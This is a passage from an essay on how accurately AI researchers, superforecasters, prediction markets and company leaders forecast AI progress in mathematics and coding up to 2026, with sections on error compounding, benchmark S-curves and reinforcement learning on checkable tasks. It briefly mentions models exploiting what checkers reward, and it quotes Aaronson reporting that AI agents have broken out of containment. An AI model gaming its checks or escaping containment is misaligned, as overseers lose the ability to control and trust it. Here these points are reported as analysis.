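People remember the forecasts that Hut, Litt and Amodei made, and people mostly remember forecasts that failed. Surveys and tournaments partly avoid this bias, because an organiser asks hundreds of people the same questions and records every answer before anyone knows the outcome. They also let readers compare groups of forecasters, such as AI researchers and superforecasters.

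### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2023 questions were nearly identical to those in the two earlier rounds, so comparing the answers shows how opinion changed.

The combined forecast of the 352 researchers who took part in 2016 gave even odds that AI would write simple Python programs, such as a routine for sorting a list, by about 2024. It gave the same odds that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by about 2050. For routinely proving theorems publishable in top journals, including choosing which theorems to prove, the date was about 2059.

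Language models could write short programs by 2021, so the first date was about three years too late. If the IMO is a fair substitute for the Putnam, the second was about 24 years too late, since AI matched the best IMO contestants in 2026. The third milestone is harder to judge because it requires AI to choose its own problems. OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of research results, but its model was working on existing open problems.

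The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 results and compares them with those from 2022.

| Survey | Researchers | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
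| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be about the same, yet in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely an event was by a certain year, and asked others in which year it would reach a certain probability. Those asked for a year generally gave earlier dates.

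Even the combined date depends partly on the analyst's choices. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that the analyst must use judgement both to fit a curve through each person's three points and to combine the curves. For example, if three researchers put the chance of an event by 2040 at 55%, 55% and 5%, the median is 55%, so the date when the event reaches a 50% chance falls before 2040. Using the mean, which is 38%, moves that date to after 2040.

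OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only about one year earlier on average. In one of the more optimistic forecasts of 2023, AI had at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, without help, by 2028. There is no agreed test for when AI became able to do this, but what Karpathy and Willison described in 2026 suggests that the forecast was, if anything, cautious.

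Forecasts for mathematics were much further off. The latest survey, described in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024 when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey, so knowing the field was clearly not enough to predict its progress. Participation bias seems unlikely to explain the error, since Grace and colleagues had checked for it in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

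### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages, in which participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other.

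By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
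| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' IMO forecast was close to Christiano's 8% and about half of Yudkowsky's 16%. The superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Questions about AI progress are rarely independent, so the table may reflect little more than one correct guess about the general pace. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

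In the tournament, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and two climate technologies, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for the climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small differences were not statistically significant.

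Individual participants of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and on AI benchmarks most people erred in the same direction.

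### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In the summer of 2025 the same institute began a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, and 60 superforecasters. Members of the public answer the same questions. The panel's forecasts reach governments. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from representatives of more than 30 countries, used the institute's work to describe possible futures.

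Benchmark scores often passed the panel's forecasts within months or even weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a contest programming benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026, but according to Todd, the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. A jump that large in a few weeks suggests that the panel, like the forecasters before Minerva, was partly relying on published scores that understated what models could already do.

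FrontierMath took a little longer. In 2025, only 23% of the experts expected it to be saturated by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel that August, was more optimistic than most, forecasting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best actual score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Comparing the 94% with the panel's forecasts is a little unfair, because the panel was forecasting scores on the original problems, before Epoch AI corrected the faulty ones. But even on the uncorrected problems, models passed Todd's forecast of 32% a year early.

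The panel's forecasts for coding agents show the same pattern. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length was measured by how long a task takes a human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

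Some of the panel's broader questions are hard to interpret. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any software engineer, and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. A reader objected that the institute had misreported the answers. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the "slow" scenario assumed more progress than some optimists expected. If so, panellists who expected less progress had no suitable answer, and the figures make the panel look more optimistic than it was.

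### Forecasts for a Millennium problem

Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) also asked the panel for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered. The median for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%.

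A year later AI had produced the Navier–Stokes proof and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the question may still resolve to "no" for 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the project, explains the terms in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The solution must have appeared in a qualifying publication at least two years earlier, and mathematicians must generally accept it. If AI only assisted, five specialists must agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

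If a journal publishes one of the 2026 proofs in 2027, the two-year wait will end in 2029. But the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before AI, took seven years to go from publication to the announcement that the conditions for the prize had been met. A similar delay would put the decision in 2034. A forecast of 20% for 2030 would then get an excellent Brier score of 0.04, even though the proof came much sooner than the forecaster probably expected.

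Mayland's forecasts were 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 figure was low almost entirely because of the two-year rule, under which a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls this "woefully off". It was far too low as a forecast of what AI would do. But if Todd was answering the panel's question, 7% was too high, because the panel's rules make a "yes" by that date practically impossible.

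Mayland based the 40% estimate mainly on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was serious or hype, and gave it more weight than most of the panel seems to have. Hassabis's timing was off by only a couple of months, although a rival company solved one first.

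The panel looks far more optimistic than respondents to the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, who expected AI to solve such a problem around 2054. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because assisting with a solution is much easier than finding one. The panel also answered just after the IMO gold medals. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) considered a stricter version, in which an AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. As late as June 2026, their median forecast was December 2035, but there were only 17 of them.

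### Todd's comparison of forecasters and company leaders

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, though slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

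The evidence for this ranking is uneven. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical answers on the Millennium question and the length of coding tasks, so neither question supports ranking one group above the other. Company leaders were not on the panel. They made their predictions in interviews and talks, usually without a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. Todd also graded his own forecasts alongside the others, though he was hard on himself.

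The choice of questions matters even more. An earlier analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Anyone who looks mainly at benchmarks will therefore find that forecasters were too cautious. Todd also includes revenue, which superforecasters underestimated. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

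Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger, which grades the public predictions it considers loudest. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, three of them from company leaders. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year. This sample is no fairer than Todd's, since it contains only five predictions, all chosen for their loudness.

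The rule of thumb nearly fits the outcome of Amodei's prediction at Anthropic, but not across the industry. It seems to work better for what happens inside the leaders' own companies than for how quickly everyone else follows.

Scores also depend on the period being judged. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's first results, contrasts its experts with industry leaders who expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. People who always expect fast progress will score best whenever progress is fast, as it was in Todd's 18 months, but they would have scored badly in the decades after Simon and Newell's predictions.

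Todd's account of his own errors is more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated gains at low benchmark scores as small, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

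The reason is easier to see with odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one missed. Doubling the odds takes a score from 2% to 4%, from 10% to 18%, and from 50% to 67%. On FrontierMath the best score rose from about 2% in November 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, so the odds went from 0.02 to 0.67, or five doublings in 13 months. Nine more months at that rate would add about 3.5 doublings, for odds of 7.5 and a score of 88%. A straight line through the same two scores gives only 66%. The reported figure for September 2026 was 94%. The corrected problems account for some of that, and it is easy to choose the right scale afterwards, but the example shows how a forecaster could know the trend and still predict far too low a score.

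### Forecasts that came close

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the actual figure as 40.7%. The Metaculus forecast for the same date was far too high.

The few dozen traders on a play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, changed their forecast quickly. In December 2024 they thought 2028 was the most likely year and gave a 20% chance that it would happen by the end of 2026. By July 2025 they had raised that chance to 57%, and 2026 had become the most likely year. Claude Fable 5 passed 80% on the corrected problems in June 2026. The traders had come closer than a panel of more than 300 experts questioned at about the same time.

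Christian Szegedy, who then worked on automated reasoning at Google, had made a longer-range forecast in 2020. He extrapolated from the progress of computers in chess and Go and expected comparable success in theorem proving by 2030. The analogy was sound because a theorem prover such as AlphaProof can use Lean to check which attempts succeeded, just as a Go program can use the rules to determine who won. Still, two games are little evidence for a trend, and Simon and Newell had been wrong about both chess and theorems in the 1950s. By the autumn of 2026, however, Szegedy's date looked conservative.

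Todd found hardly anyone who had been optimistic enough to predict the wave of solved research problems. One of the few he names is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Whether knowledge or forecasting skill helped more

Forecasts varied far more within each group than between groups, so knowing that someone was an AI expert was little help in guessing their forecast. On the Millennium question for 2040, the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. For 2030, the medians of experts and superforecasters differed by 0.1 percentage points.

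Knowledge of AI seems to have helped mainly when it was recent and specific. Researchers who published at AI conferences predicted that a major mathematical result was 30 years away. People who followed benchmark scores closely, such as the market's traders and AI Digest's survey respondents, made better forecasts about FrontierMath. Hassabis could see unpublished work. The comparison is rough because the groups answered different questions at different times, and people who choose to forecast AI progress may simply be more optimistic about it.

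It is harder to tell whether knowing mathematics helped people forecast, because none of these surveys had a separate group of mathematicians. Individual cases suggest it may not have. Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist, began applying neural networks to geometry in 2017 and so knew both subjects unusually well. In a 2024 review he described three ways AI could contribute to mathematics: building formal proofs, finding patterns in data, and using language models. He thought all three were about equally promising but language models were the least mature. In a September 2026 talk, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), he called that review "grossly outdated".

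Superforecasters underestimated AI despite their forecasting skill, but that skill helped in other ways. Mayland noticed the two-year rule and drew the conclusion that followed from it. As a group, superforecasters also changed their minds more than the experts did. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP's members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 means the most important technology of a decade and level 8 means the most important of a century. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07.

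By May 2026, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on at least one question about programming. Their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

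## What the cases share, where they differ and why the change was fast

The table pairs ten dated doubts from the earlier cases with the events that overtook them. A dash means there is no date or lag to give.

| Who doubted, and when | Test | Date passed | Lag | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, July 1997 | beating a top Go professional | March 2016 | 18 years 7 months | 2016 |
| The paper that introduced MATH, March 2021 | 40% on MATH | June 2022 | just under 16 months | – |
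| Jacob Steinhardt, August 2021 | 50% on MATH | June 2022 | under 11 months | July 2022 |
| Paul Christiano, February 2022 | gold at the IMO | July 2025 | 3 years 5 months | July 2025 |
| Terence Tao, November 2024 | FrontierMath (98% on Tier 4) | by September 2026 | at most 22 months | – |
| David Heinemeier Hansson, December 2024 | writing his code for him | by September 2026 | at most 21 months | January to September 2026 |
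| Daniel Litt, March 2025 | repeatedly writing *Annals*-quality papers | not yet when he conceded | – | February to August 2026 |
| Petrov and colleagues, March 2025 | rigorous olympiad proofs | July 2025 | under 4 months | – |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | being useful in his own coding | December 2025 | about 2 months | December 2025 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, November 2026 | the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | about a week | November 2026 |

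The latest doubts have the shortest lags, but they could hardly have had long ones. The table includes only doubts whose test AI had passed by December 2026, so a doubt from October 2025 could have a lag of at most 14 months.

Lags are easiest to compare for MATH, the olympiad and FrontierMath, because someone else had already set the problems and the scoring. Karpathy and Hansson tried agents on their own work and judged the results themselves, so their dates show when the tools became worth using for each of them. For some changes of mind, the lag can't be measured because nobody recorded a date or a test for the earlier doubts. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, used to answer Yang-Hui He's enthusiasm about AI with calm counterexamples over lunch. Yang-Hui He recalls Wiles saying "I think I have chosen a good time to retire" after OpenAI's October release.

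A lag also leaves out what the person expected. Steinhardt's forecasters expected a score of 50% on MATH to take more than four times as long as it did, an error about as large as Hut's and Coulom's for Go. These people are in the record because they were wrong, so nobody can use the size of their errors to correct the next forecast.

The doubters were mostly right about the systems they knew, and their mistake was to expect the weaknesses to last.

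### Small gains per step

One possible cause is that errors compound, as they do in long proofs and coding tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the model never repairs a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Longest task completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 68 steps |
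| 99.9% | 95% | 692 steps |

The last column comes from solving pᵗ = ½, which gives t = ln ½ ÷ ln p. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes the longest task about ten times as long, yet a benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

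They also tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, it was given a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Among models that answered without reasoning first, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Among reasoning models, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By the formula, those lengths correspond to accuracies of about 99.84% and 99.97% per step.

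The formula is only a rough guide, because accuracy doesn't stay constant. Sinha and colleagues found that models without reasoning made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested two open reasoning models on two versions of a task, one with twice as many steps as the other. The first steps were the same in both versions, but in all four experiments the models were less accurate on them in the longer version.

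Results from real software tasks also differ from what the formula predicts. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord calculated that if the risk of failure stays constant during a task, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR had found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

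Zhao shows that such data cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within every task, but an agent's success rate halves with every 15 minutes of human work on half of the tasks and with every 240 minutes on the other half. Across all the tasks, the agent succeeds 50% of the time on those that take a person about 45 minutes and 80% of the time on those that take about 10 minutes, a ratio of 4.5 between the two lengths.

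Compounding fits the coding cases and the olympiad proofs well. It doesn't explain how a model found the idea behind the unit distance proof, or why two models that wrote five flawless olympiad proofs could not solve problem 6.

Long projects may also be easier than they seem, because people can divide them into shorter tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, suggests in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that most software projects lasting many months are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. An agent that can reliably do two weeks' work might then make progress on a project of any size, although Cotra doubts that the division would ever be clean enough for this to work fully.

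One mathematical project did divide up well. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard began formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which He says would have taken a team most of a decade. In 2026 Claude finished a version in eleven days, with about 14 million lines of code. It took a somewhat different route from Buzzard's team, so the team still has work to do. Lean could check each piece separately, so an error in one could not go unnoticed and undermine the rest.

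### Why scores stay low and then climb

Benchmark scores can make steady progress look sudden. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. They predict the score as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where α depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. This curve is S-shaped, so as C rises steadily, the score changes slowly near 0%, quickly around 50% and slowly again near 100%.

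If capability rises at a constant rate, so do the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 1% to 5% raises the log-odds by 1.65, and going from 5% to 95% raises them by 5.89, so the second climb takes only about 3.6 times as long. If the first climb took five months, the second would take about 18 months. A straight-line projection from the first five months would give more than nine years.

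Much of a model's progress doesn't show in its benchmark score. A model whose chance of solving each problem rises from 0.01% to 1% gains 4.6 on the log-odds scale, more than three quarters of the gain from 5% to 95%. Yet its most likely score on the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 would be zero throughout. Ho and colleagues warned in late 2025 that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models had scored so low that improvement barely changed their scores. Tier 4 was one of the hardest benchmarks on their list, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version.

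Assuming an S-curve would not have made the 2021 forecast for MATH accurate, however. That forecast assumed a constant gain in percentage points and put the size needed to reach 40% at 10³⁵ parameters. On the log-odds scale, GPT-2's score rose by 0.22 for each tenfold increase in size and had to rise another 2.2 to reach 40%. That would have taken ten more tenfold increases, to about 10¹⁹ parameters, which is still tens of millions of times the size of GPT-3. The doubt about scaling was justified on either scale, and the score rose because the methods changed.

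MATH scores also didn't rise at a constant rate after that. Their log-odds went up by 2.6 in the 16 months to June 2022 and by only 0.8 in the following year. The S-curve is also only an approximation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves to the best scores on several benchmarks, and the best fit for one coding test levelled off at an impossible 104%. The S-curve explains why scores pass through the middle range quickly once they start to move, but it can't predict when they will start.

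### Training on checkable tasks

For checkable tasks, developers can use reinforcement learning on a large scale. A typical training loop works as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, a set of tests for code or a formal statement in Lean.
2. The model writes a group of attempts, say 16. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
3. A program checks each attempt and awards 1 for success or 0 for failure.
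4. The training software compares each reward with the group's average. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so a success is 0.875 above it and a failure 0.125 below.
5. The software adjusts the model's internal settings to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Then it moves on to the next problem.

No person has to mark the attempts, so the loop can run millions of times. Learning can also speed up as the model improves. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. When the model has a 0.01% chance of success per attempt, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. At 1%, about one group in seven does, and at 10%, about four in five do. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a task just out of reach, but much more once it occasionally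 succeeds.

A checker also makes it worthwhile to search after training, by making many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts will include at least one success 99.4% of the time, and the checker will find it, which somebody would otherwise have to do.

This explanation fits AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the coding agents. It also explains some faults, because the loop rewards only what the checker measures. Examples are the boxed answers in the olympiad proofs of March 2025 and the coding agents' needlessly long programs. METR's 2025 study also found that agents struggled in messier settings without clear feedback.

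The timing fits too, since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. METR had estimated that the length of software tasks an agent could complete doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), it has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, but growth will probably slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing. The faster rate is uncertain because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest.

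Checkability was clearly a large advantage, but AI could sometimes succeed without it. Minerva made its jump on MATH without this training loop, and OpenAI never explained how it had trained its olympiad model on proofs that no program could reliably check. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* later noted that OpenAI had still not released the "universal verifier" that people had expected to extend this kind of training to every subject.

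### General models

AlphaGo's skill was limited to Go, so its 2016 match gave mathematicians little reason to revise their expectations. But improving a language model usually makes it better at many tasks. To test how widely this holds, Ho and colleagues gave each of 179 models a single capability number and used it to predict scores on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, that number and the benchmark's difficulty and slope accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores on average.

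Some of the remaining variation reflects real specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on software tasks and worse than predicted on a benchmark that used images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

The mathematical results of 2026 seem to come from general models. One observer could see no pattern in the kinds of problem they solved. Many were in combinatorics and number theory, but people had also given the models more problems from those fields. In August an internal Claude model answered a geometry question that was about 80 years old. It showed that the six-dimensional sphere can carry a complex structure, meaning that complex numbers can serve as consistent coordinates on it. Claude then formalised the roughly 120-page proof in Lean.

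One new model could therefore make both a number theorist's and a programmer's doubts about AI out of date, even if their reasons were quite different. So the ten rows of the table count as far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence about expert judgement.

### Failures that nobody retests

Some doubts lasted because people were judging AI by outdated models. In an article from Harvard (2025), the applied mathematician Michael Brenner describes asking a two-year-old model to add 372 and 476, getting the wrong number and concluding that AI is bad at mathematics. Brenner replied that anyone would use a calculator for that. By 2026, models too were using a program for arithmetic.

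Karpathy made a similar point after changing his own mind. Dubach quotes him in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* as saying that many people had formed their view of AI in 2025 from something like ChatGPT, but "you really had to look again" from December.

How soon to test again after a failure depends on how fast the models improve. Suppose an agent fails because a task is four times as long as those it can complete half the time. If the length agents can handle doubles every seven months, a new agent will have an even chance of completing the task after 14 months. If that length grows tenfold a year, this will take about seven months. The first test also needs several attempts, since a model with a 30% chance of success fails a single attempt 70% of the time, but fails all of ten independent attempts less than 3% of the time.

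Test conditions also matter. Public models given 30 minutes failed on First Proof's second set of problems, but other systems given 24 hours solved most of them. An expert who wants to know whether a doubt still holds should therefore keep the failed tasks, record which model failed and under what conditions, and retry the tasks when a much better model appears.

Outdated tests can't explain the best-documented reversals, though. Karpathy used agents every day in October 2025, and Petrov and colleagues tested the leading models within hours of the contest. Cotra's case is even clearer, because Cotra works at METR, which measures new models. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best agent would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best agent at the time managed about five hours. The next month Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly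 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Cotra decided that 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100, according to Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had current data and extrapolated exponential growth, but underestimated its rate.

### Conditions that move

People can also keep a doubt by changing what would count as evidence against it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes this from experience in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years earlier, he and his colleagues said they would worry about AI taking over the world once they saw warning signs such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the Millennium problems. In September 2026, after both had happened, Aaronson wrote that he was simply applying the sceptical position of 2006 to the news.

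He contrasts this with a "neverending shell game" in which a sceptic says that of course AI can do the latest thing, denies ever having doubted it, and promises to reconsider when AI does something else, but then names another condition when that happens. He also recalls an old saying among computer scientists, usually credited to Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever has not been done yet, which would mean AI could never arrive.

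Changing a condition is sometimes reasonable, because a test may measure less than people thought, as Litt argued about FrontierMath. To judge a new result, Aaronson asks how he would have reacted if somebody had sent him the news twenty years early. This guards against forgetting what one used to think, but a condition from 2006 can still be a poor sign of what comes next. Aaronson concludes that the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, has already begun, but meeting his old conditions is not enough to show this.

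It helps to write down in advance what a result would change, as Christiano did for the olympiad and Epoch AI did for its open problems. Most people in the table admitted their mistakes promptly, so changing the conditions after a result explains little about their cases. It may explain more about people who never published a change of mind, whom a table of reversals mostly leaves out.

### Correct doubts that nobody retells

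*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". The cases seem to support this, but experts' mistaken doubts make better stories, so they are retold more often. Suppose experts express 100 doubts and AI overturns 20 of them within two years. If journalists and bloggers retell 15 of those 20 but only two of the 80 that held up, 15 of the 17 well-known doubts will have been wrong. A reader who knew only those 17 would conclude that experts are wrong 88% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

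The best protection is a list of problems fixed before the results were known, such as FrontierMath's open problems. By autumn 2026 there were 49 of them, and He reports that AI had solved five by itself and people using AI had solved another five. The ten included one of the three problems rated as potential breakthroughs, but 39 problems remained open. The success rate on Adamczewski and Bloom's list of Erdős problems was lower.

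The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and Binder's count both used fixed lists of cases that were not selected by outcome, and both show AI advancing faster than forecasts or past trends suggested. Selection bias can explain the impression that experts are nearly always wrong, but it can't explain these results.

Expert opinion has also moved in the other direction. The podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded a video explaining why many experts expected human-level AI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back. He then reviewed the evidence for the latest acceleration and found it less decisive than it first appeared, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

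### Tests, fields and money

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that benchmarks often saturate because the leading models' scores become too close to tell apart, not because the models have fully mastered the task. Older and smaller benchmarks saturated more. Keeping the questions private made no consistent difference after accounting for a benchmark's age.

He goes too far in the other direction when he infers from scores of about 90% on Tier 4 that AI can solve nine in ten well-defined research problems. Tier 4 consists of problems whose writers already knew the answers, and each answer had to be a single exact number. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on those problems but 3% on the Erdős list.

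This objection limits what a result proves about the field, but it doesn't make Tao's forecast for FrontierMath or Christiano's for the olympiad any more accurate, because both were about the tests themselves.

Howlett (2026), in *The summer AI ate math*, also reports that several AI companies had made mathematics their top priority, hoping to persuade investors that they were on the way to superintelligence. The mathematician Sarah Hart agrees about the motive and, in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026), compares the choice to chess, which people had also regarded as the ultimate intellectual challenge. Howlett adds a more practical reason, that companies want to sell systems whose output customers can verify, and that mathematics is the cleanest way to demonstrate one.

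Progress in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to subjects that companies have neglected. For the same reason, forecasters had to predict investment as well as technology.

Money explains less about the individual results. By Aaronson's figure, OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for Navier–Stokes, several times Binder's estimate for the solution alone. But Navier–Stokes was an outlier in Binder's figures, and a small team built the olympiad model. Training the models cost an enormous amount, but companies would have trained them anyway to sell for other work. Money was also not enough before the methods existed. For example, nobody claimed the Ing Foundation's top prize for Go.

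## Forecasting which tasks remain out of reach

By late 2026, the remaining doubts about AI mostly concerned work that a program cannot easily check, such as inventing a method, running a research project or satisfying a client. Several groups had built tests of whether AI could do such work, and AI did much better on some than on others.

### AI research

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time to find a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

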